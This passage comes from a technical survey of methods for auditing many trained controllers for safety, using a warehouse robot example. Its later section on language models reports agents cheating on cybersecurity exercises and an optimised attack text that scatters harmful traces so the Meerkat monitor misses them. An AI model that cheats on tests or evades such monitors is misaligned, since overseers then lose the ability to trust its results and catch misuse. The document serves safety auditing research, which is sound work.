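The fraction α is n/(n + 16), where n is the number of the controller's states in the cloud, so 16 states move the centre halfway. The program then joins the new centres into one vector. The distance between two controllers is half the sum of the squared differences between their centres, scaled by each cloud's spread and weight.

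The researchers tested the method on five standard control tasks, using 100 saved versions of the policy from each training run. They checked whether the distances correlated with differences in reward and stayed stable with little data. Supervectors gave stable distances from fewer episodes than two simpler methods, one of which fitted a single Gaussian to each policy's states. Counting visits to a grid of cells also worked well on the small tasks, but on a simulated walking robot, whose state has 24 numbers, it needed more than the 64 gigabytes of memory available.

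For an audit, the formula for α has two drawbacks. A single visit to a cloud moves its centre only 1/17 of the way, so a rare excursion hardly changes the vector. Above a few hundred visits, additional visits also have little effect. α is 0.984 after 1,000 visits and 0.998 after 10,000, so two controllers can look almost identical even if one enters a dangerous area ten times as often. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could also adapt the clouds' weights, which would record frequency.

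Supervectors require episodes from every controller. Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *π2vec*, avoid this by working from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method starts with an encoder, usually a ready-made image network, that turns each camera picture into a list of features φ. For each policy, they then train a second network to predict the successor features, a sum of all future features in which later ones count for less:

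ψ(s) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are those that the policy would pass through from s, and γ is a number below 1. If a feature is 1 when the robot is close to a person and 0 otherwise, and the robot would be close only at s₂ and s₃, then with γ = 0.9 that feature's total is 0.81 + 0.73, or 1.54. The network learns from single recorded steps. Its target for a state is the features observed there plus γ times its own prediction for the next recorded state, assuming that the policy under study chooses the next action. This lets it predict totals for a route that no robot has driven. Finally, the method averages ψ over a fixed set of reference states, each from a different recorded trajectory.

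Scarpellini and colleagues tested whether these vectors could predict the reward of policies left out of the fitting, and compared them with vectors of the policies' actions in the same reference states. On a real robot that inserts gears, the rank correlation between predicted and measured reward was 0.618 for π2vec and −0.545 for the action vectors, so the action vectors tended to rank the policies backwards. That π2vec result used CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions; with an untrained image network, the correlation was −0.207. The advantage also varied by task. On a real block-stacking robot, the correlation was 0.785 for the action vectors and 0.775 for the best π2vec version. On the simulated Metaworld tasks, it was 0.347 for the action vectors and 0.254 for π2vec with CLIP, though choosing the best image network for each task raised π2vec to 0.460.

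The encoder and the recordings both limit what the vector can show. If the encoder's features don't change when a person steps into the aisle, the vector can't reflect how the controller treats people. If no recorded robot ever went near the open edge, the second network has no data on what happens there.

### Probing states

Network fingerprinting uses only a policy's actions and learns which states to test it in. *Policy Evaluation Networks* (Harb, Schaul and colleagues, 2020) starts with a few probing states made of random noise, feeds each one to the policy, and joins the resulting actions into a vector, the fingerprint. A second network predicts the policy's total reward from the fingerprint. Training adjusts both this network and the probing states to make the predictions more accurate, so the probing states move towards inputs where a policy's action helps predict its total reward.

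For CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers generated 1,000 random policies, ran each for 100 episodes, and trained only on those that averaged at most 30 of a possible 100 points. They then adjusted new policies step by step to raise the predicted reward. With 20 probing states, these policies scored close to the maximum when run in the task. Feeding all the parameters of a multi-layer policy into the second network instead did not work.

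Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, asked how few probing states are enough. For Swimmer, a simulated worm that moves forward by bending its joints, they took three learned probing states, recorded an optimal policy's actions in them, and trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. This network scored 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. For Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, five states were enough for a score of 2,200. A two-legged walker was harder, and their usual training method needed at least 50 probing states to score above 2,000.

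The experiment measured return, the total reward in an episode, which reveals very little about rare events, so the result doesn't show that an auditor could check a controller with only three probing states. The copy scored 9 points below the original. A controller that matched the original in 97.5% of episodes and earned nothing in the rest would show the same gap. A total failure in one episode out of 1,000 would lower the average by only 0.36 points. Placing a probing state where such a failure would show up therefore does almost nothing to improve predictions of return, which is what the training rewards.

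The experiment also showed only that a new network fitted to three actions can perform well, because networks tend to fill in the gaps smoothly. Other controllers with the same three actions may still behave differently. Controllers C and D agree in 18 of 19 cells, and any set of questions that omits the south-east corner gives them identical fingerprints. Faccio and colleagues say that different policies may need different probing states.

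An auditor could train the second network to predict collisions instead of reward, but the network would need examples of collisions. In the earlier warehouse case with 60 unsafe controllers, running each controller for 50 episodes would expose only about three of the unsafe ones, too few for the network to learn where the auditor should look.

### Choosing the reference states

A difference in a state with weight zero adds nothing to an action distance, however large it is, so a distance of zero means only that two controllers agree in the states the auditor included. A difference in a state with a small weight adds very little. If the distance is 1% and the reference set has 10,000 equally weighted states, the controllers may still choose completely different actions in 100 of them, and those could be the 100 states next to the open edge. The choice of reference states therefore usually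 matters more than the formula for D(s).

Researchers choose these states in different ways. Kanervisto and colleagues counted every cell in their grid comparisons, including unreachable ones. Bettini and colleagues use observations from fresh episodes and avoid situations that the policies did not see in training, because a policy's behaviour there may be undefined. This is sensible for measuring what a team has learned, but a safety auditor has reason to seek out such situations, since a robot forced off its route by a pallet still has to choose an action. The learned probing states may be physically impossible, so a disagreement in one of them may have no practical meaning.

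Drawing reference states at random from normal operation at least supports a statistical claim. If an auditor draws 3,000 states independently and two deterministic controllers agree in all of them, the zero-failure bound gives 95% confidence that they disagree in less than 0.1% of normal operation. Neighbouring states in an episode are not independent, so each sampled state should come from a separate episode. A disagreement rate just below 0.1% would still mean almost 700 disagreements in 100,000 episodes of seven decisions each.

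Zhang and colleagues (2022) suggest that concentrating the weight on key states could fix the doorway problem, but they point out that an auditor can't identify those states from the action probabilities alone. The auditor needs other information, such as the floor plan, accident reports, or the moments just before a random policy hit someone in the simulator.

For the invented warehouse, a reasonable reference set might contain 1,000 states from normal operation, 1,000 in which the robot is close to a person or an edge, and 1,000 reached by pushing the robot off its route. All should come from simulated episodes, so that they are known to be reachable. The auditor should fix the set before comparing any controllers and report the distance for each group separately. If two controllers disagree in 50 of the states near a person or an edge and nowhere else, the distance is 5% for that group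 but only 1.7% for the whole set. Once the states have been collected, comparing all 2,000 controllers takes six million network evaluations and no further episodes.

### Choosing a measure for a safety audit

If the audit has to state a failure rate, the auditor should measure failures directly. No behavioural distance can be converted into a failure rate, as the harmless detour and the one-in-1,000 fall show. But when failures are rare, most unsafe controllers will show no failures in a short test, so the test can't distinguish them from safe ones.

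For finding faults, the action distance on hazard states is a better choice. It takes little compute, works before any failure has occurred, and identifies the states in which controllers disagree, which the auditor can use as test cases. If a simulator can start from those states, the auditor can also compare the next states to filter out disagreements with no immediate effect, such as pushing against two different walls. Since a dangerous choice can take several steps to cause harm, the auditor should let some of these runs continue to the end.

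Visitation distances and supervectors are instead suited to grouping controllers that use the floor in similar ways, so that the auditor can test some from each group. Controllers in the same group can still differ in how often they fail. π2vec could also group controllers when running them all is impractical, if the recordings cover the relevant parts of the floor and the encoder's features reflect the hazards.

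Published tests of these methods mostly check whether a distance or vector predicts reward, so they are weak evidence about safety. An auditor can run a more relevant test by copying a few controllers, then modifying some copies to take a harmless detour and others to take a dangerous action, on rare occasions, near a person. If the measure ranks the detours as bigger changes than the dangerous actions, the auditor should change the reference states or their weights before using the measure on the real population.

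## Using disagreements to find unsafe behaviour

Comparing actions gives an auditor a list of states in which controllers choose differently. To find out which of those choices are dangerous, the auditor has to let them play out and judge what happens.

### Differential testing

In differential testing, software engineers give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and look for different outputs. If two calculators give clearly different square roots of 2, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to trained controllers, because usually nobody knows the best possible behaviour in a complex task.

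To compare two controllers, the auditor saves a simulator state, runs the first controller from it, restores the state, and runs the second with the same random numbers. If the outcomes differ, the auditor flags the state. The oracle, which in the warehouse is the simulator's contact check, then determines whether either outcome was unsafe.

A robot often has several acceptable moves, whereas a square root has one right value. From the south-west corner of the empty warehouse floor, going east and going north both lead to seven-step routes. A disagreement therefore shows only that at most one choice is strictly best. Both choices may be safe, or both may be unsafe, for example if the robot should stop for a person but one controller keeps its speed and the other accelerates.

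*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) separates disagreements that come from different abilities from those that come from different preferences. In the test task, a car has to merge into a lane where another car is driving, and it can succeed either by speeding up and merging in front or by holding back and merging behind. Gajcin and colleagues count a disagreement as a matter of preference if both controllers strongly favour their own action, give the current state similar values, and reach states to which they give similar values after a fixed number of steps. The values come from Q-values, a controller's learned estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. They scale the values to between 0 and 1 and suggest a tolerance of at most 0.1 when judging whether two values are similar. If one controller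 ends in a state it values at 0.8 and the other in one it values at 0.4, the second controller is probably just less able.

Disagreements that come from preference can still be dangerous, so the oracle has to judge them as well. For example, a controller trained mainly for speed may give a high value to a state half a metre from another car, and the filter would then classify a near miss as a difference in preference.

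### Following one controller and querying another

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes a procedure for collecting disagreements between two controllers. The procedure needs a simulator that can save and restore its state.

1. One controller, the leader, runs an episode. In every state, the program also queries the other controller, the disagreer, for the action it would take.
2. If the two actions differ, the program records a disagreement state and saves the simulator.
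3. The disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps (five in one test environment and ten in the other), and the program records where it goes.
4. The program restores the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement.
5. After ten episodes, the controllers swap roles and the program repeats the process, because the leader determines which states the pair reaches.

This can produce far more disagreements than anyone could watch. The program ranks them by how far apart the two branches end up:

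importance = |V(leader's last state) − V(disagreer's last state)|

V is the sum of the values that the two controllers give to a state, each scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the leader's last state has values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the disagreer's has values of 0.3 and 0.2. The importance is then 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. For the harmless detour on the warehouse floor, the two branches meet again after two steps, so the importance is zero. The program makes a video of the five highest-ranked disagreements, showing both controllers at once and leaving out clips that overlap too much.

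In the first of two user studies, 74 people watched videos of controllers playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The three controllers scored 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 on average. Some participants saw disagreement videos, and the others saw a separate video of each controller's most important moments, made with an older method called HIGHLIGHTS. The disagreement group was significantly better at picking the stronger controller in all three pairings. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best controller was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs.

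The second study asked 45 people which of two simulated cars showed more of a certain trait. The disagreement videos led to significantly better answers for one pair of cars, but Amitai and Amir attribute most of that improvement to the separate video of a car trained to keep its distance, which happened to show the car only in the right-hand lane. On one question about another pair, the disagreement videos did somewhat worse, but not significantly. Neither study found a significant difference in how confident or satisfied people were.

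The studies show that people can use disagreements to judge skill, but they didn't ask anyone to look for unsafe behaviour. The ranking also depends on the controllers' own Q-values. If neither controller lost reward in training for passing close to people, both may give a near miss a high value, and the clip will rank low. A safety auditor can rank by the oracle's results instead, which also works for controllers that have no Q-values.

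### States that many controllers fail

The warehouse population has almost two million pairs of controllers, too many to go through one at a time. It takes less work to run a group of controllers from the same state and count how many fail. Betten and colleagues use this approach in Multi-Policy Test Case Selection to build a set of tests that can be reused on other controllers. Each test is a simulator state plus a fixed key for the random numbers, so a deterministic policy always produces the same episode from it. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail.

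The exception excludes hopeless situations, such as a robot that starts at full speed a centimetre from a wall. If one policy passes, the test is solvable, so any failure is due to the policy. With 15 policies, a state that 14 of them fail scores 0.93, and one that all 15 fail scores 0.

The method sorts tests into a grid by how varied the policies' paths are and how certain the policies are of their actions, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell. Choosing only the highest-scoring tests could fill the set with near copies of one situation.

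Betten and colleagues tried this on their four video games, counting a policy as failing if the episode ended within ten steps. They selected tests using 15 policies and then ran them on 20 others of similar strength. For comparison, they also collected tests that a single policy had failed. When the candidates came from MDPFuzz, a program that searches for failures by making small random changes to starting states, the 20 policies failed 60.7% of the multi-policy tests in Seaquest and 49.8% of the single-policy ones. In the other three games, the failure rate was about 5 to 17 percentage points higher on the multi-policy tests. When the search itself used the difficulty score, the difference was 6 to 23 points across the four games.

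The solvability check made a large difference in Space Invaders, where only 38% of the failures that MDPFuzz had found for a single policy could be passed by at least one policy. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are impossible to pass, so a raw count of failures could make a controller look much worse than it is.

The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of policies, but each added policy brings less benefit. The highest possible score is 0.5 with two policies, 0.8 with five, 0.93 with 15 and 0.95 with 20. The grid increased variety in three of the four games and slightly reduced it in Breakout. In Space Invaders, the policies encountered about 31 different observations per test with the grid, compared with 2.3 when the researchers took the 2,500 highest-scoring tests.

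All the policies for a game came from the same training script, so the tests may be less challenging for controllers trained differently. A safety auditor should also keep a separate file of the states that every controller fails, because some of these failures may come from faults that the whole population shares.

### A short test for future controllers

A company that keeps training new controllers can't run every test on each of them. Morrill, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, developed a method called RPOSST that picks a few tests from a large pool. It starts with the scores of some existing policies on every test in the pool. It then searches for a small set of tests whose weighted average comes close to a policy's score on the full pool.

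Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023) treats choosing tests as a game between two players. One player chooses the tests, and the other chooses the policy whose score on those tests is most misleading. The paper gives an example with five policies and five races. Only the best policy wins the hardest race, but using that race as the only test gives a large error for another policy. That policy scores −1 in the hardest race and averages 0.4 over all five, an error of 1.4. A different race is a better single test because its largest error for any policy is 0.6.

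The full method also allows for uncertainty about how important each test will be later. It draws N combinations of a policy and a set of importance weights, and minimises the average error over the k worst of them. With k = 1 and N = 100, the tests have to work for the worst of 100 combinations, while with k = N only the average error over all the combinations matters.

The most realistic experiment used the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The pool contained 46 policies, 43 trained and three that came with the game. Every pair raced 20 times, and racing against each opponent counted as one test. RPOSST reduced the 46 opponents to two. The policies won about half their races against one of these. The other was weaker, and the best policies almost always beat it, but it separated the worst policies from the rest. Racing against only these two identified the same three strongest policies as racing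 against all 46, with 23 times less testing. In 100 repetitions with different policies held out, RPOSST chose this pair 90% of the time.

When Morrill and colleagues changed the scoring to 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and −1 for a collision, every method they tried had larger errors. A more basic problem for safety is that the short test only has to reproduce an average. Suppose a policy wins against 45 opponents and always collides with the 46th. Its full score is 44/46, or 0.96. A two-opponent test that leaves out the 46th gives it 1.00, an error of only 0.04, but misses the collision.

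The accuracy guarantee extends to future policies only if their results are mixtures of those already in the table, so it doesn't cover a controller with a new fault. However, RPOSST can start from a list of required tests. The warehouse company could put tests for its known hazards on that list and let RPOSST choose the rest.

### A challenger trained on the tested controller's logs

Differential testing needs at least two good controllers, and training a second one from scratch can take considerable resources. Delta, the system in He and colleagues, instead trains the second controller, or challenger, on records from testing the first. A program searches for safety failures in the first controller for two hours, and Delta saves every episode. The challenger learns from these records alone, without further runs in the environment. Because the records include successes, failures and unusual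 situations, the challenger can sometimes combine good parts of different episodes into a better one.

Delta then runs both controllers from the same starting states for another two hours. If the challenger earns more total reward, Delta reports an optimality issue, meaning that the tested controller could have done better. The search favours starting states that are unfamiliar, lead the two controllers along different paths, or give the challenger a large advantage.

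Across five standard control tasks, the best training method for the challenger led to an average of 2,518 issues per task, ranging from 106 for balancing a pole on a cart to 5,450 for Acrobot, a swinging pendulum with two links. The experiments set the reporting threshold at zero, so any advantage in reward counted as an issue, however small and whether or not the behaviour was unsafe. For example, a robot that takes one unnecessary step can produce an issue without endangering anyone. The comparison can also miss unsafe behaviour, because a controller that gains reward by passing closer to a person would win.

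Reward and safety overlapped in these tasks. In Acrobot, for example, a safety failure was defined as a total reward below −100. He et al. retrained the tested controllers on the challengers' better episodes and found fewer safety failures in all five tasks. However, replaying old failures can make a repair look much more successful than it is. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, failures in the known dangerous starting states fell by 74%, from about 154 to 40, but a fresh search found about 106 new failures, only 31% fewer than the original search found.

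The main experiments used deterministic environments. For a version of Hopper with random wind, Delta ran both controllers five times from each starting state and reported an issue only if a statistical test favoured the challenger at the 5% level. It found about 88 issues. Even with this test, an auditor who checked 1,000 states in which the two controllers were equally good would get up to about 50 false alarms.

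An auditor with 2,000 controllers already has plenty of challengers. They can use the same procedure, replacing reward with the oracle's result, and flag a state when one controller hits a person and another doesn't.

### From a pile of disagreements to a finding

Suppose the warehouse auditor has queried all 2,000 controllers in the 1,000 reference states near a person or an edge. In 640 of these states, at least one controller does not choose the most common action. The following procedure, illustrated with invented numbers, reduces these 640 states to a few findings.

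One fault usually appears in many similar states, so it helps to cluster them. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, Delta's 3,752 issues fell into about 58 cells of starting states. Grouping the tested controller's runs by how similar their paths were left only three or four patterns. The number of groups depends on how similar runs must be to be grouped together, and for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, it ranged from about 445 to 1,506. The warehouse auditor groups states by the person's position relative to the robot and by the actions the controllers choose, which gives 40 groups.

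For each group, the auditor lists the controllers that make the less common choice and the recipes they came from. A controller that is often alone in its choice deserves a closer look, as does a minority drawn entirely from one recipe. The minority may still be right, since it may contain the only controllers that detected a hazard.

To rank the groups by consequence, the auditor runs two controllers from five states in each group, one that makes the common choice and one that makes the less common choice. For each of these 400 short runs, the auditor records any collision and the shortest distance to a person or an edge. In 28 groups, both controllers stay well clear, so the auditor puts these groups at the bottom of the list and continues with the other 12.

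**Replay.** The auditor replays the runs for the 12 groups with 20 sets of random numbers per state, using the same sets for both controllers. This takes 2,400 runs and gives 100 results for each choice in each group. If a controller has memory, the replay must include the steps before the disagreement, so that its memory holds what it would in a real episode. The table shows four of the groups.

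| Situation | Common choice | Collisions | Less common choice | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steps out of a side aisle | 1,940 brake | 0 of 100 | 60 continue | 45 of 100 |
| Person crouches behind a trolley | 1,850 steer around | 12 of 100 | 150 stop | 0 of 100 |
| Person stands still at a wide corner | 1,300 pass on the right | 0 of 100 | 700 pass on the left | 0 of 100 |
| People approach from both ends of an aisle | 1,100 reverse | 30 of 100 | 900 stop | 34 of 100 |

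The minority is unsafe at the side aisle, and the majority is unsafe with the trolley. The choice at the wide corner looks like a harmless preference, although 100 runs without a collision can't rule out a collision rate of up to about 3% in that situation. In the narrow aisle, both choices are dangerous, and the difference between 30 and 34 collisions is too small to show that either is safer. There the auditor should try other controllers, or even random policies, to see whether any of them avoids the collision. If none does, the mistake may be entering the aisle.

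**Confirm.** A person watches the recordings to check the oracle's results, since a contact check might, for example, count contact with a trolley as contact with a person. The auditor also has to show that the flagged controllers reach the situation on their own. The 60 controllers that continue at the side aisle each run 150 episodes from ordinary starts, 9,000 in total. The situation arises 20 times and leads to nine collisions, or about one per 1,000 episodes.

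The whole procedure uses 11,800 runs, less than 12% of the budget, and identifies all 60 controllers. Using the full budget to run 50 episodes per controller would expose only about three of them. Comparison did much better here because the reference set included the side aisle and most controllers braked there. If all 2,000 had kept going, there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

The trolley fault is harder to confirm. If a person crouches behind a trolley in one episode out of 12,000, each of the 1,850 controllers hits someone about once in 100,000 episodes. Even the full budget would produce only about one such collision. The auditor can confirm that the situation occurs in ordinary episodes, then multiply its estimated frequency by the 12% collision rate from the replays. This estimate is less certain than a direct count, but the fault affects over 90% of the population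 and the company should fix it.

### Comparing versions of a language model

Researchers also use comparison to audit language models, which can operate software as agents. Prompts take the place of reference states. But two models almost never answer a prompt in exactly the same words, so the auditor has to look for patterns in the differences.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models from their outputs alone. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first, another language model describes the differences between each pair of answers, and a program groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". The second feeds all the answers through a separate language model and uses a sparse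 autoencoder, which breaks that model's internal activity into recognisable features, to find the features that occur more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The researchers report how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis was right about which model showed it. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the first gave more general descriptions.

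Both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the newer preview version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version. The share of answers with equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Neither change is a safety problem in itself.

Two other tests used models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave in a particular way. One model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods discovered that it gave harmful advice. That hypothesis identified the right model every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. The other model had learned to assume that the user was a woman. Both methods missed this because the assumption rarely showed in the model's answers to these prompts.

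The choice of prompts therefore limits what the comparison can find, just as the choice of reference states does for a robot. If a dangerous answer appears once in 1,000 prompts on average, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing none. Kempf and colleagues say that auditors can choose prompts that target a particular concern. They also warn that language-model judges can be unreliable and that their evaluation can't count the differences that both methods miss. They add that nobody has tested these methods enough to rely on them alone for a safety audit.

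### Searching the records of many agents

Sometimes the auditor can't rerun the agents and has only their traces, the step-by-step records of what they did. Checking each trace separately can miss a violation that is spread across several of them. For example, a user might assemble ransomware by asking in separate conversations for a program that encrypts files, recovery instructions, and a web page demanding payment, each of which could be innocent on its own.

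*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system that searches for such combinations. Meerkat first groups similar traces into a hierarchy of clusters. Given a written safety rule, a language-model agent then inspects suspicious clusters, compares traces within and between them, and scores each trace by how likely it is to be part of a violation.

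Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat on traces from CyBench, a set of cybersecurity exercises for AI agents. It found that agents had cheated instead of solving the exercise in 16 of the 464 successful runs (3.4%), about four times the previous estimate. They also ran it on 364 traces from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The developers' software around the model was giving it files that, in two tasks, clearly contained the correct answer. When the researchers replaced every result whose trace mentioned those files with the result of the next-best entry that used the same model, the score fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped from first to 14th place. They checked these findings by hand.

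Meerkat is much weaker when a few harmful traces are hidden among hundreds of ordinary ones. In one test with 100 harmless traces for every harmful one, its average precision on misuse involving biology was 0.142, where 1 means all the harmful traces rank at the top. Checking traces one by one scored close to zero. Results also varied between runs on the same records. In a difficult cybersecurity case, Meerkat ranked traces better than chance in only one run out of ten at the lowest computing effort and in five out of ten at the highest. A single search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the records contain no harmful traces.

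Deliberate evasion makes the problem worse. Stein and colleagues added text to the harmful traces, optimised to make the clustering step scatter them among unrelated groups. On ten misuse cases, average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01, close to that of a random ranking. The attack required access to the model that Meerkat used to measure similarity, so an auditor who expects evasion has good reason to keep that model secret and repeat the search with a different one.

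## Estimating failure rates for many controllers from shared trials

Replaying disagreements can show that a controller is dangerous at a side aisle. A buyer also wants to know how often it will hit someone, and measuring that for 2,000 controllers would take millions of ordinary episodes. An auditor can learn more from each episode by testing mostly where failures are likely, or by using one episode as evidence about several controllers, but either method requires correcting the raw counts.

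### Drawing hard starts more often

A controller might fail only from hard starts, such as those with a person standing in a blind corner. If 1% of starts are hard and the controller fails in 1% of those, its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. An auditor who draws starts as they occur in normal operation would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

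If the auditor draws a hard start half the time instead, each episode fails with probability 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, and about 600 episodes give the same chance. The raw failure rate is much too high, because hard starts are 50 times as common in the test as in operation. To correct this, the auditor counts each failure from a hard start as 0.02 of a failure (1% divided by 50%). If three of the 600 episodes fail, the estimate is 3 × 0.02 / 600, which is 1 in 10,000.

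This technique is importance sampling. In general, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ W × C,

where n is the number of episodes, C is 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise, and the weight W is the start's probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the test. The method also makes the estimate more precise. For a standard error of a tenth of the true rate, the auditor would need about a million ordinary episodes, but only about 20,000 with hard starts half the time.

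To set the weights, the auditor must know how common hard starts are in operation. If their true share is 2% and the auditor assumes 1%, the estimate is half what it should be. In a simulator, the auditor can check the share by drawing many starts without running any episodes.

### The overlap condition

The correction works only if every start that could occur in operation and lead to failure has a probability above zero in the test. This is called the overlap condition. It is needed because weights can only adjust trials that took place, so they can't make up for starts the auditor left out.

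An estimate can also mislead when the condition holds but the test rarely includes some of the dangerous starts. If the controller in the example also fails from easy starts once in 10,000 episodes, its overall failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. Only 300 of the 600 test episodes begin from easy starts, so there is a 97% chance that none of those fails, in which case the auditor will typically report about half the true rate. In the other 3% of audits, a failure from an easy start counts as 1.98 failures and pushes the estimate to about 17 times the true rate. The estimate is still correct on average, but most audits would underestimate the failure rate.

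### Learning which starts are hard

An auditor often doesn't know which starts are hard. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from each start. Good controllers fail too rarely to provide enough failures to train on. After 300,000 training episodes, their simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the network on records from earlier in the humanoid's training, when it fell more often. The network's inputs were the start and a description of the controller's version, such as how far its training had progressed.

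To estimate the failure rate, the auditor uses the prediction f(x) for each start x as follows:

1. Draw a start from normal operation and accept it with probability √f(x). If it is rejected, draw another.
2. Run the controller from the accepted start. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
3. After the last episode, divide the total by the number of episodes and multiply by the average of √f(x) over a large sample of ordinary starts. Calculating this average requires no episodes.

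If the network predicts 1 for hard starts and 0.0001 for easy ones, the auditor accepts every hard start and 1% of the easy ones. About half the episodes then begin from hard starts, and a failure there counts as about 0.02, as before. The network has overestimated the risk of hard starts a hundredfold, but the weights correct for this. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the overlap condition holds.

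The rule uses a square root because the auditor controls the start but not the random events that follow. Uesato and colleagues prove that this rule gives the most precise estimate when the predictions are accurate. If one start is four times as likely as another to lead to failure, it is only twice as likely to be tested, relative to its normal frequency.

An auditor who only wants to find a failure can draw a batch of starts, run the controller from the start with the highest prediction, and repeat with new batches until the controller fails. The table compares both uses of the predictor with ordinary testing. The figures for the first failure are medians over five controllers.

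| Measure | Simulated racing car | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, ordinary testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, ordinary testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

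An estimate counted as successful if it fell within a factor of three of the true rate, and the table gives how many episodes were needed to succeed 95% of the time. The savings are much smaller here than for finding a first failure, because the estimate has to reflect every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop after one. For the humanoid, the search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

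The researchers also tried rerunning the starts that had caused failures during training. This simple method often beat ordinary testing, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, because that controller had learned to handle those starts. It could still fall from others.

The goal of another experiment was to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid controller. Thirty-six versions never failed during ordinary testing, so they could not be ranked against each other. Testing with the predictor selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing selected.

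This method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final one. If the final controller has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give low scores to the starts that lead to it, and the test will rarely include them. Uesato and colleagues note that training on weaker controllers usually makes the predictor overestimate risk, which reduces this problem. They also suggest running an ordinary test alongside, which at most doubles the number of episodes, and using its result if it finds several failures.

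The warehouse company already has training records from 2,000 runs, so an auditor could train one predictor for the whole population. That predictor might still miss faults that appear only late in training. For example, a controller may start taking corners at full speed only once it has learned to drive well.

### Changing the odds during an episode

The predictor chooses only how a trial starts, but in a warehouse the danger often comes later, when someone steps into the aisle. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, adjust the probabilities of random events at every step.

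If a person normally steps out with probability 1% and the test raises this to 20%, a time step has a weight of 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, when the person steps out, and 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, when they don't. The weight of the episode is the product of the weights of all its time steps.

The method learns which events to make more common. It estimates the probability of failure from each state, and scales an event's probability by how much the event would raise that estimate. For example, if stepping out raises the chance of failure from 0.1% to 2%, the event becomes 20 times as likely in the test. A lower limit on the adjusted probabilities prevents the weights from becoming extreme.

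On a small grid task with a failure probability of about 0.4%, the estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary testing. That is about 35 times fewer episodes, but only about nine times fewer time steps (8,884 compared with 78,300), because the adjusted episodes were longer. The method requires a simulator in which the tester knows the probabilities of the random events and can change them.

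### Reusing one controller's episodes for another

All these methods still test one controller at a time. A simple way to reuse a recorded episode for a second controller is to weight it by how much more or less likely that controller was to choose the same actions. But some weights can become very large in long episodes. If the recorded controller chose randomly between two directions at each of seven steps, and the second controller always follows one fixed route, on average only one recorded episode in 128 matches that route, and it has to count 128 times. As Chen and colleagues note, the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

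Trajectory stitching reuses single steps instead of whole episodes. Dann, Ghavamzadeh and Marinov introduced it for this purpose in *Multiple-Policy High-Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2023). If several controllers choose the same action in a state, the tester can use one sample of what happens next for all of them. The tester then joins these samples into a complete trajectory for each controller.

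For example, in the harmless detour on the warehouse floor, controllers E and F each make seven moves, five of which are the same moves from the same cells. Testing the controllers separately takes 14 samples, but with stitching nine are enough.

According to Chen and colleagues, the number of episodes that stitching needs grows roughly as

(H²/ε²) × E[Σ 1/d_max(s)] + SH²K/ε.

H is the number of steps in an episode, ε is the error allowed in each controller's average total reward, S is the number of states, K is the number of controllers, and E is the average over random outcomes. The sum covers the state-action pairs in the stitched trajectories, and d_max(s) is the highest probability with which any of the controllers reaches state s. If the controller most likely to reach a state does so in only 1% of episodes, each sample of that state takes about 100 episodes.

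Chen and colleagues give a case where stitching works badly. K controllers each choose a different first action, but every action leads to the same rare state with the same small probability p. Because the first actions differ, the controllers can't share samples of the first step. The chance that at least one stitched trajectory reaches the rare state is about pK, and sampling that state then takes about 1/p episodes. The expected number of episodes is therefore proportional to K, even though all the controllers have the same distribution of outcomes.

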